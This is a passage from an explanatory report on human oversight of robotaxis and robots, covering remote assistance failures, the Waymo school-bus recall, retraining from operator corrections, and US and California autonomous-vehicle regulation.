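| January 2026 | Austin | 9 mph | The car hit a construction barricade |
| May 2026 | Houston | 2 mph | The car left a dead-end road and hit a hidden tree stump |
| August 2026 | Dallas | 0.4 mph | The car hit a parked SUV while passing between it and a concrete mixer |
| August 2026 | Austin | 1 mph | The car hit a dumpster in an alley |

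In the first two cases, a safety monitor was in the car and had asked for the help, but the collision still happened.

Video takes time to reach a remote driver, and the driver's commands take time to reach the car. Tesla has not disclosed its delays. If each direction takes 250 milliseconds and the operator needs one second to react, a car moving at 10 mph travels 6.7 m before the brakes engage and another 1.4 m while braking, or about 8.1 m in all. A driver in the seat with the same reaction time would stop in 5.9 m.

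Delay probably doesn't explain the slowest collisions. At 0.4 mph, a car moves only about 9 cm during the two delays combined, so the operator in Dallas more likely misjudged the gap or could not see it. Cameras near the bumpers, or an automatic stop that stays active during remote driving, might have helped more than a faster connection.

Crash reports leave out the remote interventions that went well, so Electrek's observation that every intervention in them ended in a collision doesn't show how often interventions fail. Outsiders can't judge Tesla's operators without knowing how often they take over, and Tesla doesn't publish that number.

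In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the independent newsletter Motorhead (2026) counts the five among 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes up to September 2026. It found no description of remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Waymo's staff never drive its cars remotely, so the absence of such reports from Waymo reflects a difference in practice rather than skill.

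Motorhead also found that Tesla recorded its automated system as engaged in all five cases, and that in two of them only the written narrative mentioned the remote operator. Anyone counting crashes from the data fields alone would have blamed the software for what a person did. Logs should therefore record who commanded each movement.

### The school bus in Austin

Remote advice can also go wrong, as it did in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The sequence comes from preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026):

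1. A school bus heading west stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended.
2. An empty Waymo heading east, on the other side of the undivided road, was the first vehicle to stop for it.
3. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
4. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another car passed in the eastbound lane next to the Waymo.
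6. An agent in Novi replied "No".
7. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

There was no collision. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* estimated that the investigation would take 12 to 14 months from January. The case is part of a series of violations that led NHTSA to open a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars in November, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports.

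The car responded correctly at first and would have obeyed the law if it had waited. The public account doesn't explain why the agent answered "No". The agent may have had a poor view of the lights or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading.

The wording of the question may have contributed. It asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could refer to either. If "Yes" and "No" were the only choices, an agent who could not see the signals had no good answer. A safer question would ask only whether the stop arms are out and include an "I can't tell" option that keeps the car stopped.

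### Why a good adviser can make a cautious car worse

Adding a person's judgement to a machine's can make the result worse, although people usually assume it can only help. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car stops and asks human agents 1,000 times whether a bus is loading, and the bus is loading in 900 of those cases. If the agents answer correctly 95% of the time, they will wrongly say "No" in 45 of the 900 cases and correctly say "No" in 95 of the other 100. The car therefore receives 140 "No" answers, and the bus is loading in 45 (32%) of those cases.

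A car that always obeys the answer would avoid 95 unnecessary waits but make 45 illegal passes, none of which it would have made without asking. As with alarms on a reliable robot, a low error rate still produces many wrong answers when the reported condition is rare.

The car could instead combine the answer with its own estimate. It had put the chance that the bus was loading at 90%, and a "No" should lower that only to 32%. This is still far too high to drive past children, so the car should keep waiting. A "No" from a second agent would lower the chance to about 2%, but only if the two agents made unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely when both see the same video.

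All seven companies that Markey questioned claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The kind of check that Motional describes could still let bad advice through. A car can reject an instruction to drive into an obstacle because its sensors detect the obstacle, but in Austin the lane past the bus may well have been clear. The agent gave the car false information, that the signals were not active, rather than proposing a dangerous movement. Once the software accepted this, it treated passing the bus as legal.

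Several checks could catch such an error:

- The car could treat the stop as a stored order, like the one proposed earlier for police officers, which ends only when its own sensors detect that the arms have folded or the bus has moved off.
- An answer that makes the car more cautious could take effect immediately, while one that releases it from a legal stop would need a second agent with a different camera view.
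- If the car does pass, it could do so at walking pace, so that it can stop for a child who steps out.
- Reviewers could compare every answer that released a car with the video from the next minute, and count the wrong ones.

The first check would fail if the sensors had missed the signals, and it could leave a car stuck behind a broken-down bus. In those cases the company still needs a person, preferably one with more time and a better view.

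### What the companies told Senator Markey

Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox in February 2026. None would disclose how often its remote staff intervene. Interiano wrote only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility replied that its rate changes constantly and that figures from different companies are not comparable and could mislead.

The objection about comparability is partly valid, because one company might count every confirmation while another counts only new routes. Regulators could deal with that by defining what to count, as they have for crashes. Motional did give one figure, saying that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. Because this is a share, it doesn't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

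Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. But a low rate of requests would be a poor target, because a developer can reach it by making cars request help less often when they are uncertain. Markey also asked in his letter how often the human input changed the car's plan. That figure and a record of what happened when no one answered would be more informative than the request rate.

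Waymo is the only one of the seven with remote staff overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and half in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The overseas agents must hold a local driving licence but do not need an American one. Markey's office considers this a safety risk and asks whether the agent in the school bus case had an American licence and whether the agent's connection was slow. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff.

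The school bus case is weak evidence against overseas staff, because the NTSB says the agent was in Michigan. Network delay is also an unlikely explanation, since the car had stopped and then moved off while the bus's arms were still out. The concern about local rules is still reasonable, because a driver trained abroad may never have learned the law on stopped school buses. But an American licence doesn't guarantee that someone in Michigan knows Texas traffic law. Testing agents on the rules of each city they serve would address the problem more directly than requiring a licence from either country.

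The companies' network delays also differed. The table adds the distance a car would travel in each delay.

| Company | Reported one-way delay | Distance at 35 mph | Distance at 2 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms; worst case 500 ms | 1.6 to 2.2 m; 7.8 m | 0.1 m; 0.4 m |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | 2.3 m | 0.1 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 3.1 m | 0.2 m |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 ms | 3.9 m | 0.2 m |
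| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | 4.7 m; 1.3 m | 0.3 m; 0.1 m |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 ms | 5.2 m | 0.3 m |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed | – | – |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established such a limit for remote assistance. Of the missing delay figures, Tesla's therefore matters most, because its staff drive the cars remotely.

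In remote assistance, the person's thinking time is far longer than the network delay. If an answer takes ten seconds, the extra tenth of a second to reach an assistant in the Philippines adds 1%.

Working conditions vary too. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts. Those at May Mobility work for less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Answering occasional questions is less monotonous than watching a road, but a tired specialist can still misread a picture. None of the letters from Aurora, May Mobility and Motional gives an error rate by hour of the shift.

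### When every car asks at once

Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at a time for 3,000 cars in February 2026. If we assume each request takes 30 seconds, the team can answer 140 a minute, or one per car every 21 minutes, which may be plenty on an ordinary day.

If something makes every car send a request once every five minutes, 600 requests arrive each minute and 460 go unanswered. The queue eventually levels off, because a waiting car sends no new requests. After ten minutes, about 2,000 cars would be waiting. The numbers would settle at about 700 cars driving and 2,300 stopped, each waiting about 16 minutes for an answer.

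A problem in one city could generate more requests than the whole team could answer. If it caused 800 cars to each ask for help every five minutes, they would send 160 requests a minute. A company that planned its staffing from the average number of requests would not foresee this, because it would be assuming that cars need help at unrelated times.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested the remote supervision of Waymo's cars. A substation fire cut off about 130,000 PG&E customers and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and obstructed traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes asks a person for confirmation. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests for confirmation came at once that some cars had to wait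 in the road for an answer.

At 30 seconds each, 7,000 confirmations would take a team of 70 only 50 minutes. That would have been manageable if spread over an afternoon and evening, and only some of the crossings needed confirmation. If the 30-second assumption is roughly right, the problem was that the requests arrived together. Adding staff would have helped less than eliminating unnecessary requests. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

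This remedy calls for less checking, whereas the car at the school bus needed more, because waiting has different consequences in the two situations. A car that waits beside a school bus delays a few people for a minute, while wrongly telling it to proceed could kill a child. Hundreds of cars waiting at dark junctions can block ambulances, and the rule for a four-way stop gives each car a reasonably safe way to proceed. A developer should therefore decide how much checking to require separately for each kind of question.

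An operator can also answer a question once for many cars. For example, an operator who confirms that traffic signals are out across a district could send that fact to every car there, instead of answering the same question hundreds of times. But one wrong answer would then mislead hundreds of cars, so a second person should approve such an answer, and it should expire automatically.

Cars should also be able to wait somewhere harmless. A car that asks for help from the middle of a junction needs an answer within seconds, but if it pulls over first, a 16-minute queue only inconveniences its passenger. Motional sends field staff when nobody can solve a problem remotely, but during a city-wide failure the staff may be stuck in the same traffic. The same power cut can weaken the mobile network that carries the requests.

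### Robots with a distant operator

A humanoid robot can do chores its software has not learned if a person elsewhere moves its arms, usually with a headset and hand controllers. The robot company 1X included remote operation when it opened orders for NEO, a household humanoid, in October 2025. If NEO cannot do a chore alone, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee who guides the robot remotely. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch, and an operator controlled everything she saw it do.

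Remote control of a household robot is much closer to Tesla's remote driving than to Waymo's advice, and it can last for a whole chore instead of a few metres. With a 250-millisecond delay in each direction, an arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels 12.5 cm in the time it takes for video of a mistake to reach the operator and a correction to come back, which is far enough to knock a glass off a counter. The robot's own limits on speed and force therefore need to stay active while a person is in control.

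The share of the work that operators do determines whether a robot service can grow. In the earlier example, 10,000 household robots each work two hours a day. If operators control them for a quarter of that time, they work 5,000 hours a day, which takes about 700 people working seven hours each. If the share falls to 2.5%, about 70 people are enough. Customers also need to know the share, because it shows what they would lose if the connection failed or the company closed.

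As with cars, average demand for operators understates how many are needed at busy hours. Many owners will want the dishes done after dinner, so demand will peak even when nothing has gone wrong. Booked sessions spread this demand out, but a robot stuck holding a hot pan can't wait for one. It needs a fallback that works without an operator, such as lowering the pan onto the stove.

Privacy is a bigger problem in a home than in a robotaxi. Motional's remote agents see only through the exterior cameras and cannot hear the cabin. A household robot's operator has to see inside the home, including any letters, medicines and children in view. 1X said at launch that owners would approve each session, could mark rooms as off limits and could have the software blur people.

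Blurring protects people's identities but makes supervision somewhat less safe. An operator may recognise a blurred shape as a child but miss that the child is crying or has something in its mouth. The company also has a reason to keep the recordings, because VLAs learn from this kind of human-guided movement. May Mobility says it does not keep the raw data it streams to its agents after a session ends. A robot maker that wants to train on the video can't make the same promise, so it should ask for consent to training separately from consent to the chore.

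The control channel is also a security risk. Interiano points out that Aurora's trucks do not allow remote control of steering or braking, so neither staff nor outsiders can drive one remotely. A robot built for remote operation lacks this protection, so its maker has to verify each operator's identity, and the owner needs a switch on the robot that disconnects the operator without relying on the network.

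Remote operation also makes demonstrations hard to interpret. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus humanoids mingled with guests and served drinks with the help of remote operators, which many viewers of the videos did not realise. Such a performance shows that the robot's hands can hold a cup and that its motors are strong and precise enough for the movement, but not that the robot could find the cup, choose the movement or notice a spill by itself, because a person did those things.

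A demonstration with partial help needs the same scrutiny. Suppose a robot finishes 90 of 100 chores, but an operator steps in during 40 of those 90. The robot succeeds 90% of the time with help, but finishes only 50% of the chores alone. It might have finished somewhat more alone if the operator had waited, since some of the 40 interventions may have been unnecessary. To find out, the tester has to run some trials in which the operator intervenes only to prevent harm. The tester should then publish both rates with the number of attempts.

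## Correcting an agent and checking that the fix worked

When a remote operator frees a robot's stuck arm, a recording of the intervention shows what the robot should have done. Developers retrain the model on such recordings, which can remove a fault or only make it harder to detect.

### From takeovers to training data

A robot that has only copied skilled operators has rarely seen a tilted cup, so one small error leads to more. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell addressed this problem in 2011 with DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

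1. Train the model on an expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the model act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each situation.
4. Add her answers to the training data, retrain the model on all of it, and return to step 2.

After a round or two, the data includes the tilted cups that this model produces. If the model can learn the expert's answers and the mistakes are recoverable, the expected number of errors grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task rather than the square of that length.

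Step 3 is awkward with a real machine. An expert who names a steering angle without controlling the car cannot feel how it responds, and meanwhile a half-trained model is driving. *HG-DAgger* (2019), by Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, changed this step (HG means "human-gated"). The person lets the model drive, takes over when she thinks it is getting into danger, and hands back control once the car is safe. Only her driving becomes new training data. The method also uses the model's uncertainty when she took over to set a threshold for later warnings.

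Training a model only to imitate its teacher does little to make it faster or more precise than that teacher. HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, therefore combines human corrections with reinforcement learning on the real robot. The robot attempts a task and receives a reward when an image classifier classifies the attempt as a success, and a person steps in with a hand controller when the robot gets stuck. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task, the robots succeeded almost every time at jobs such as inserting computer memory and assembling furniture. On average, they succeeded twice as often as robots trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast. But even 100 successes in 100 trials would be consistent with a 3% failure rate, and each new task needed its own training.

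Physical Intelligence applied a similar idea to a VLA in π∗0.6, which it announced in November 2025. This model learns from demonstrations, corrections and its own unaided attempts. A second network predicts how much time remains until the task is finished, and training uses the change in that prediction to judge each movement:

advantage = time remaining before − time remaining after − time spent

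Suppose the network predicts 40 seconds remaining, the robot spends 5 seconds on a grasp, and the prediction rises to 50 seconds because the cup has tipped over. The advantage is 40 − 50 − 5, or −15 seconds, so the model learns to treat that grasp as poor. Physical Intelligence reported that this training more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. But halving a 20% failure rate still leaves one failure in ten, which is a lot for an unsupervised robot.

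Corrections can also continue after deployment, as in R2-VLA and in Yuan and colleagues' system. Each round of retraining can change how the robot behaves, so its monitor needs recalibrating too.

### What corrections leave out

Operators can correct only the failures they notice. Suppose a robot drops an object 60 times and delivers the wrong object 40 times. If its operator notices every drop but only one in ten wrong deliveries, the new training data will contain 60 corrections for drops and 4 for wrong deliveries. The retrained robot may drop far fewer objects but still deliver the wrong ones. Its operator will see fewer failures and may conclude that the robot is nearly fixed.

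Late corrections cause a different problem, because they teach the agent to recover from a mistake but not to avoid it. If a gripper closes off-centre at second 3, the cup slips at second 5 and the operator takes over at second 6, her correction teaches the robot to rescue a slipping cup. That is useful, but HG-DAgger would record nothing about the grasp that caused the slip. Similarly, a driver who brakes hard in front of a row of cones teaches the car's software to brake near cones, when it should have changed lanes 200 m earlier.

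A method that judges every movement, as π∗0.6's does, can in principle trace a failure back to an earlier mistake, such as a bad grasp. Without such a method, a reviewer can watch the recording backwards from the moment the operator took over, mark where the trouble began, and have an expert demonstrate the task from that point. Reviewers should also remove unnecessary takeovers, because if a nervous operator grabs the arm whenever it passes a glass, the robot learns to avoid glasses.

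### A procedure for repairs

Retraining on corrections suits small, frequent errors, but a serious fault in a fleet needs a more deliberate repair:

1. Reproduce the failure from the logs, in simulation or on a closed course.
2. Find the mechanism, and check that removing it makes the failure disappear.
3. Keep the agent out of the situations in which it fails until the repair is ready.
4. Change the software, the training data or the instructions to staff.
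5. Rerun the old test scenarios as well as the new one, because a repair can break something else.
6. Release the change to a few machines before the rest.
7. Count recurrences per encounter with the situation, and reopen the case if they continue.

The work each step takes depends on the agent. The developer of a game agent can reload the saved position and try a repair hundreds of times in an afternoon. A robot maker has to repeat the test on several robots, since worn grippers or a shifted camera may be part of the cause. For a road vehicle, the last step is usually the hardest, because a fault can be too rare to count in any one city and still occur every week across the fleet.

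### The school-bus violations of 2025

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove down its whole left side, passing close to children who were getting off and then the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an inquiry on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

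Waymo explained the mechanism in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A 20 August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, the software sometimes determined that a car correctly waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

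The error therefore came from two parts of the software that each had a sensible purpose. Testing the new prediction method alone might have shown an improvement. To catch the fault before release, Waymo would have needed to rerun complete encounters with stopped buses (step 5), from several directions and for long enough to see whether the car remained stopped.

This history also weakens the argument that accumulated mileage shows the system is safe. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles by July, but according to the company the behaviour appeared only with the August software, so those miles provided no evidence about it. Koopman had argued in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the fault was old, Waymo should have found it sooner, and if it was new, the safety record from earlier miles did not carry over. Waymo's filing supports the second possibility, but it may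 not cover every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six violations "since May", a period that begins three months before the August release.

Waymo's own monitoring found what the company calls the first known event, also on 22 September, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove past the stop arm. Engineers identified the behaviour in October, a safety committee approved an urgent correction on 30 October, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritised clearing the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction.

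### Operating while the repair was unfinished

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). The district had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a student who had just walked in front of the car was still crossing. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at those times or planned to. Koopman writes that the company refused.

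The request covered more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, so it would have been expensive. Waymo could also argue that its passengers might otherwise have travelled with human drivers, who crash more often. But there were cheaper options than a full suspension. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to route around the buses. Waymo had no such public plan, although it restricted its cars the following spring when they drove into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes.

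Waymo justified continuing by saying that the November software performed "better than human drivers" at school buses. Koopman roughly estimates that the cars were perhaps ten times worse. Neither has published how many buses the cars and human drivers encountered, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement. Human drivers are also a low standard. In the 12 January 2026 incident that the NTSB is investigating, five other vehicles passed the same bus.

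### Violations after the remedy

Waymo's staged release was too short to show whether the correction worked. Its cars were committing about 1.5 violations a week in Austin up to 20 November, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. At that rate, they would have committed only two or three violations there during the 12-day release even if the correction had done nothing. The district reported five more in November after Waymo said it had updated the software (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)), though some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update. An investigator would need each car's software version to know whether it had been updated, and NHTSA asked for that information.

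School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that Austin's total had risen to 24 by mid-January 2026. Allowing for holidays, the district had about five weeks of school between 20 November and then, so the rate was roughly one violation a week. The old rate would have produced seven or eight violations over those weeks. Chance could easily explain the difference, so these figures are weak evidence that the November correction helped.

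At least one of the later violations happened in a different way. On 12 January the car drove on only after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. Correcting the car's priorities would not prevent that mistake, so the two faults need different repairs. On 14 January, according to the NTSB, a Waymo passed a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause for either incident.

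On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether Waymo's earlier remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is confidential and that a query is not a finding that the remedy failed.

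A finding that most incidents came after the remedy is hard to interpret without knowing how many miles the vehicles drove before and after it. Suppose that NHTSA knows of 25 incidents before the remedy and 30 after it. If the first 25 occurred over nine weeks at two million miles a week (18 million miles) and the other 30 over 36 school weeks at four million miles a week (144 million miles), the rate fell from 1.4 to 0.2 per million miles, a reduction of 85%. People also look harder for violations once a fault is in the news, which raises the later count further.

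### Judging "no citations since March"

In response to the query, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". The citation claim is consistent with NHTSA's finding if most of the later incidents happened during the winter, or if nobody issued a citation for them.

The statement is stronger evidence than it may seem, because Austin had about 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November. At the 2025 rate, Waymo's cars would have committed about 30 violations in that time. If they really committed none, the rate is very probably below 0.15 a week, a tenth of the 2025 rate. Something Waymo changed after January would then have worked much better than the November remedy.

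A citation requires someone to see the violation and report it. Koopman notes that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching. In a city without bus cameras, a year with no citations could be weak evidence that the fix worked. Waymo's first known event did not lead to a citation. The weekly rate could also fall because the cars meet fewer buses, for example if Waymo routes them around school stops. Rerouting would protect children in the meantime, but the cars would still have the fault when a bus took an unexpected street.

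NHTSA asked for the most important missing number in December 2025. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) told Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. To judge the repair, an outsider would need:

- the number of encounters with buses whose lights were flashing or whose stop arms were out, for each month, city and software version;
- the number of times a car passed the bus in those encounters, whether or not anyone issued a citation;
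- the number of encounters in which a remote worker's answer released the car;
- any changes in routes or operating hours that kept cars away from buses.

Even if the cars commit no violations in 100 encounters, they could still be passing almost 3% of stopped buses. Showing that the rate is below 0.03% would take 10,000 encounters without a violation. Fleet-wide totals could hide a problem in one city, so the regulator should check each city's figures separately.

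Waymo's logs could also miss violations in which the car failed to recognise the bus. Austin's bus cameras offer a way to check. If they recorded 20 passes and Waymo's logs contained only 15 of them, the logs would be missing about a quarter, and the regulator could use that rate to correct the totals for cities where the buses have no cameras.

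## What laws and standards require

NHTSA could demand counts of school-bus encounters from Waymo only because a law gives it that power. Some laws require a developer to prove that its product complies before release, while others let the developer certify its own product and the regulator act later. The table lists the main duties as of late 2026.

| Setting | Before release | After release | Must a person supervise? |
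|---|---|---|---|
| Car, United States (federal) | The maker certifies that the equipment meets federal standards | Crash reports, defect reports and recalls go to NHTSA | No |
| Robotaxi, California | The company gives the DMV test results and a safety case, and the DMV decides | The company reports crashes and stranded cars; the DMV can restrict the service | Nobody in the car, but emergency crews must be able to reach remote staff |
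| Car, Britain | The developer shows the government that the car drives safely and legally | Inspectors can investigate; the government can suspend approval | Not for immediate intervention |
| Car, European Union | The maker satisfies a national approval authority | The maker reports incidents to that authority | Depends on the design |
| Car, China | Companies apply to ministries and cities for pilot permission | They report to the same authorities | A ready driver at Level 3; usually remote staff for robotaxis |
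| Robot, European Union | The maker declares conformity; an outside body checks some learned safety functions | Authorities can order a withdrawal | Some mobile robots need a supervisory function |
| Robot, United States | No general approval | Employers answer for workplace safety; makers report dangerous consumer products | No general duty |
| Game agent | Nothing specific | Platform terms apply | No |

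### Self-certification in the United States

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and how well a car protects people in a crash. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply, and NHTSA can check afterwards. None of these standards defines how well an automated system must drive. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that there are no federal standards for remote assistance either.

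NHTSA therefore relies on learning about problems quickly. Its Standing General Order, in force since 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes that happen while an automated or Level 2 system is operating or within 30 seconds after it stops. Since June 2025, companies have had five days to report the most serious crashes and can report many minor ones monthly.

In an audit opened in August 2025, NHTSA (2025) identified numerous crash reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes. Most had been due within one or five days. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA followed up in October with *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). Late reports can make a company's latest months look safer than they were, so analysts should wait before comparing those months with earlier ones. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of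 Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also criticised gaps in the agency's data in connection with Tesla's safety claims.

Companies must notify NHTSA of a safety defect within five working days and remedy it free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall. A car that drives badly can therefore be legal to sell until someone establishes that its behaviour is a defect.

### The Cybercab audit

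Tesla's Cybercab has no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and several federal standards assume that a car has them. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 and certified that they met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day, according to the file, and announced it the next day.

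The dispute is about the word "applicable". NHTSA is examining whether Tesla decided that some standards do not apply to a car without the usual controls. If a standard specifies how a brake pedal must work, a car without a pedal might fail the standard, or the standard might not apply to it. The first reading could ban a safe car for lacking a part it doesn't need. The second could let a manufacturer avoid a rule by removing the part, even if the rule's purpose still matters. For example, a driverless car doesn't need a mirror, but it does need to detect what is behind it.

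NHTSA is working on eight rule changes, including ones on brake pedals, windscreen wipers and mirrors, and says the existing standards remain in force until it finishes. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) says Tesla and the Trump administration both want fewer barriers but may disagree about the pace. A manufacturer can apply for a temporary exemption, generally limited to 2,500 vehicles a year. The audit concerns the certificate, so a favourable result would not show that the Cybercab drives well.

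### The pending federal bills

The SELF DRIVE Act, one of two approaches Congress is considering, would require federal safety standards for automated vehicles by September 2027 and override state restrictions. A House Energy and Commerce panel approved it 12 to 11 in February 2026, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. Supporters want one set of rules for the whole country. Depending on its final wording, the bill could weaken powers like the one California used to take Waymo's cars off its freeways.

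The House transportation committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act, which covers driverless trucks, by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) describes only this committee vote, although its headline suggests that the whole House passed the bill. The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard under which manufacturers certify that their trucks are at least as safe as human-driven ones. It would also require a person on board when a truck carries hazardous materials or a vehicle carries mainly children.

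According to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, the bill would not itself authorise any truck to operate. Remote staff who perform the driving task would need commercial licences and would have to work in the United States or its territories. The bill would give the manufacturer of a Level 4 truck the human driver's duties, but leave courts to decide who pays after a crash.

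The House transportation bill would also remove an unintended obstacle to driverless trucks. Federal rules require someone to place warning signs on the road around a disabled truck, which is impossible if nobody is aboard. Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that Aurora has a waiver to use flashing beacons on the cab instead, but must renew it every three months.

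The House did not expect to vote on the transportation bill before its August recess (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*). The bill was still in dispute on 18 November, when *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reported on the campaign against it. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

### California's permits

California requires a company to get permission to test autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, then to test them without one, and then to deploy them commercially. Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, the company must complete 50,000 test miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). To charge fares, it also needs separate approval from the state's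 utilities commission, according to the commission's letter to Waymo (CPUC, 2026).

Test driving over these distances can reveal major faults but cannot establish that the cars are safe. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash show only that the injury crash rate is probably below 60 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 per million miles. Even 500,000 miles without an injury crash would lower the upper limit only to six per million. The DMV therefore also requires a safety case, and must be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk.

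The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists the changes that need a new approval, such as a new type of road, an increase of more than 15 mph in maximum speed, or even a small extension of the service area. Ordinary software updates are not on the list, so the August 2025 release that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses would apparently not have needed approval under these rules.

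Since July 2026, remote staff have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. They must also be able to immobilise a car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. If an official declares an area off limits, the company has two minutes to tell its fleet to leave or avoid it, though a stuck car may take longer to leave. These duties respond to failures such as those during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that dispatchers called Waymo 31 times that day and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call.

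California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires remote assistants and remote drivers to have a driving licence, which can be foreign. Remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive for at most 11 hours in a shift, but remote drivers of cars have no such limit. Companies that operate driverless vehicles must also give the DMV a safety case that states the average and maximum delay between the vehicles and their remote assistants. Some companies withheld these figures from Senator Markey.

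Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and manufacturers have 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The committee points out that the notice carries no set penalty, so its effect depends on what the DMV does with it.

The new rules also replace reports of "disengagements", when a test driver took over or the system switched itself off. A cautious driver could make a good system look bad in those reports. Companies now report system failures and cars stranded in traffic, and those still testing also report hard braking.

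Before April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars obstructed emergency crews in 2023, it had to persuade the company to halve its fleet. The DMV can now limit a fleet's size, restrict the roads, hours or weather conditions it operates in, or require a safety driver. It can act immediately against an "imminent hazard", defined as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete.

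The DMV used that power in its November order against Waymo's freeway service. Potter reports that the DMV has given no timeline for lifting the restriction. A partial restriction is easier to justify than a full suspension because it leaves service running on roads where the cars perform well, so a regulator may be willing to impose one sooner.

### What a safety case contains

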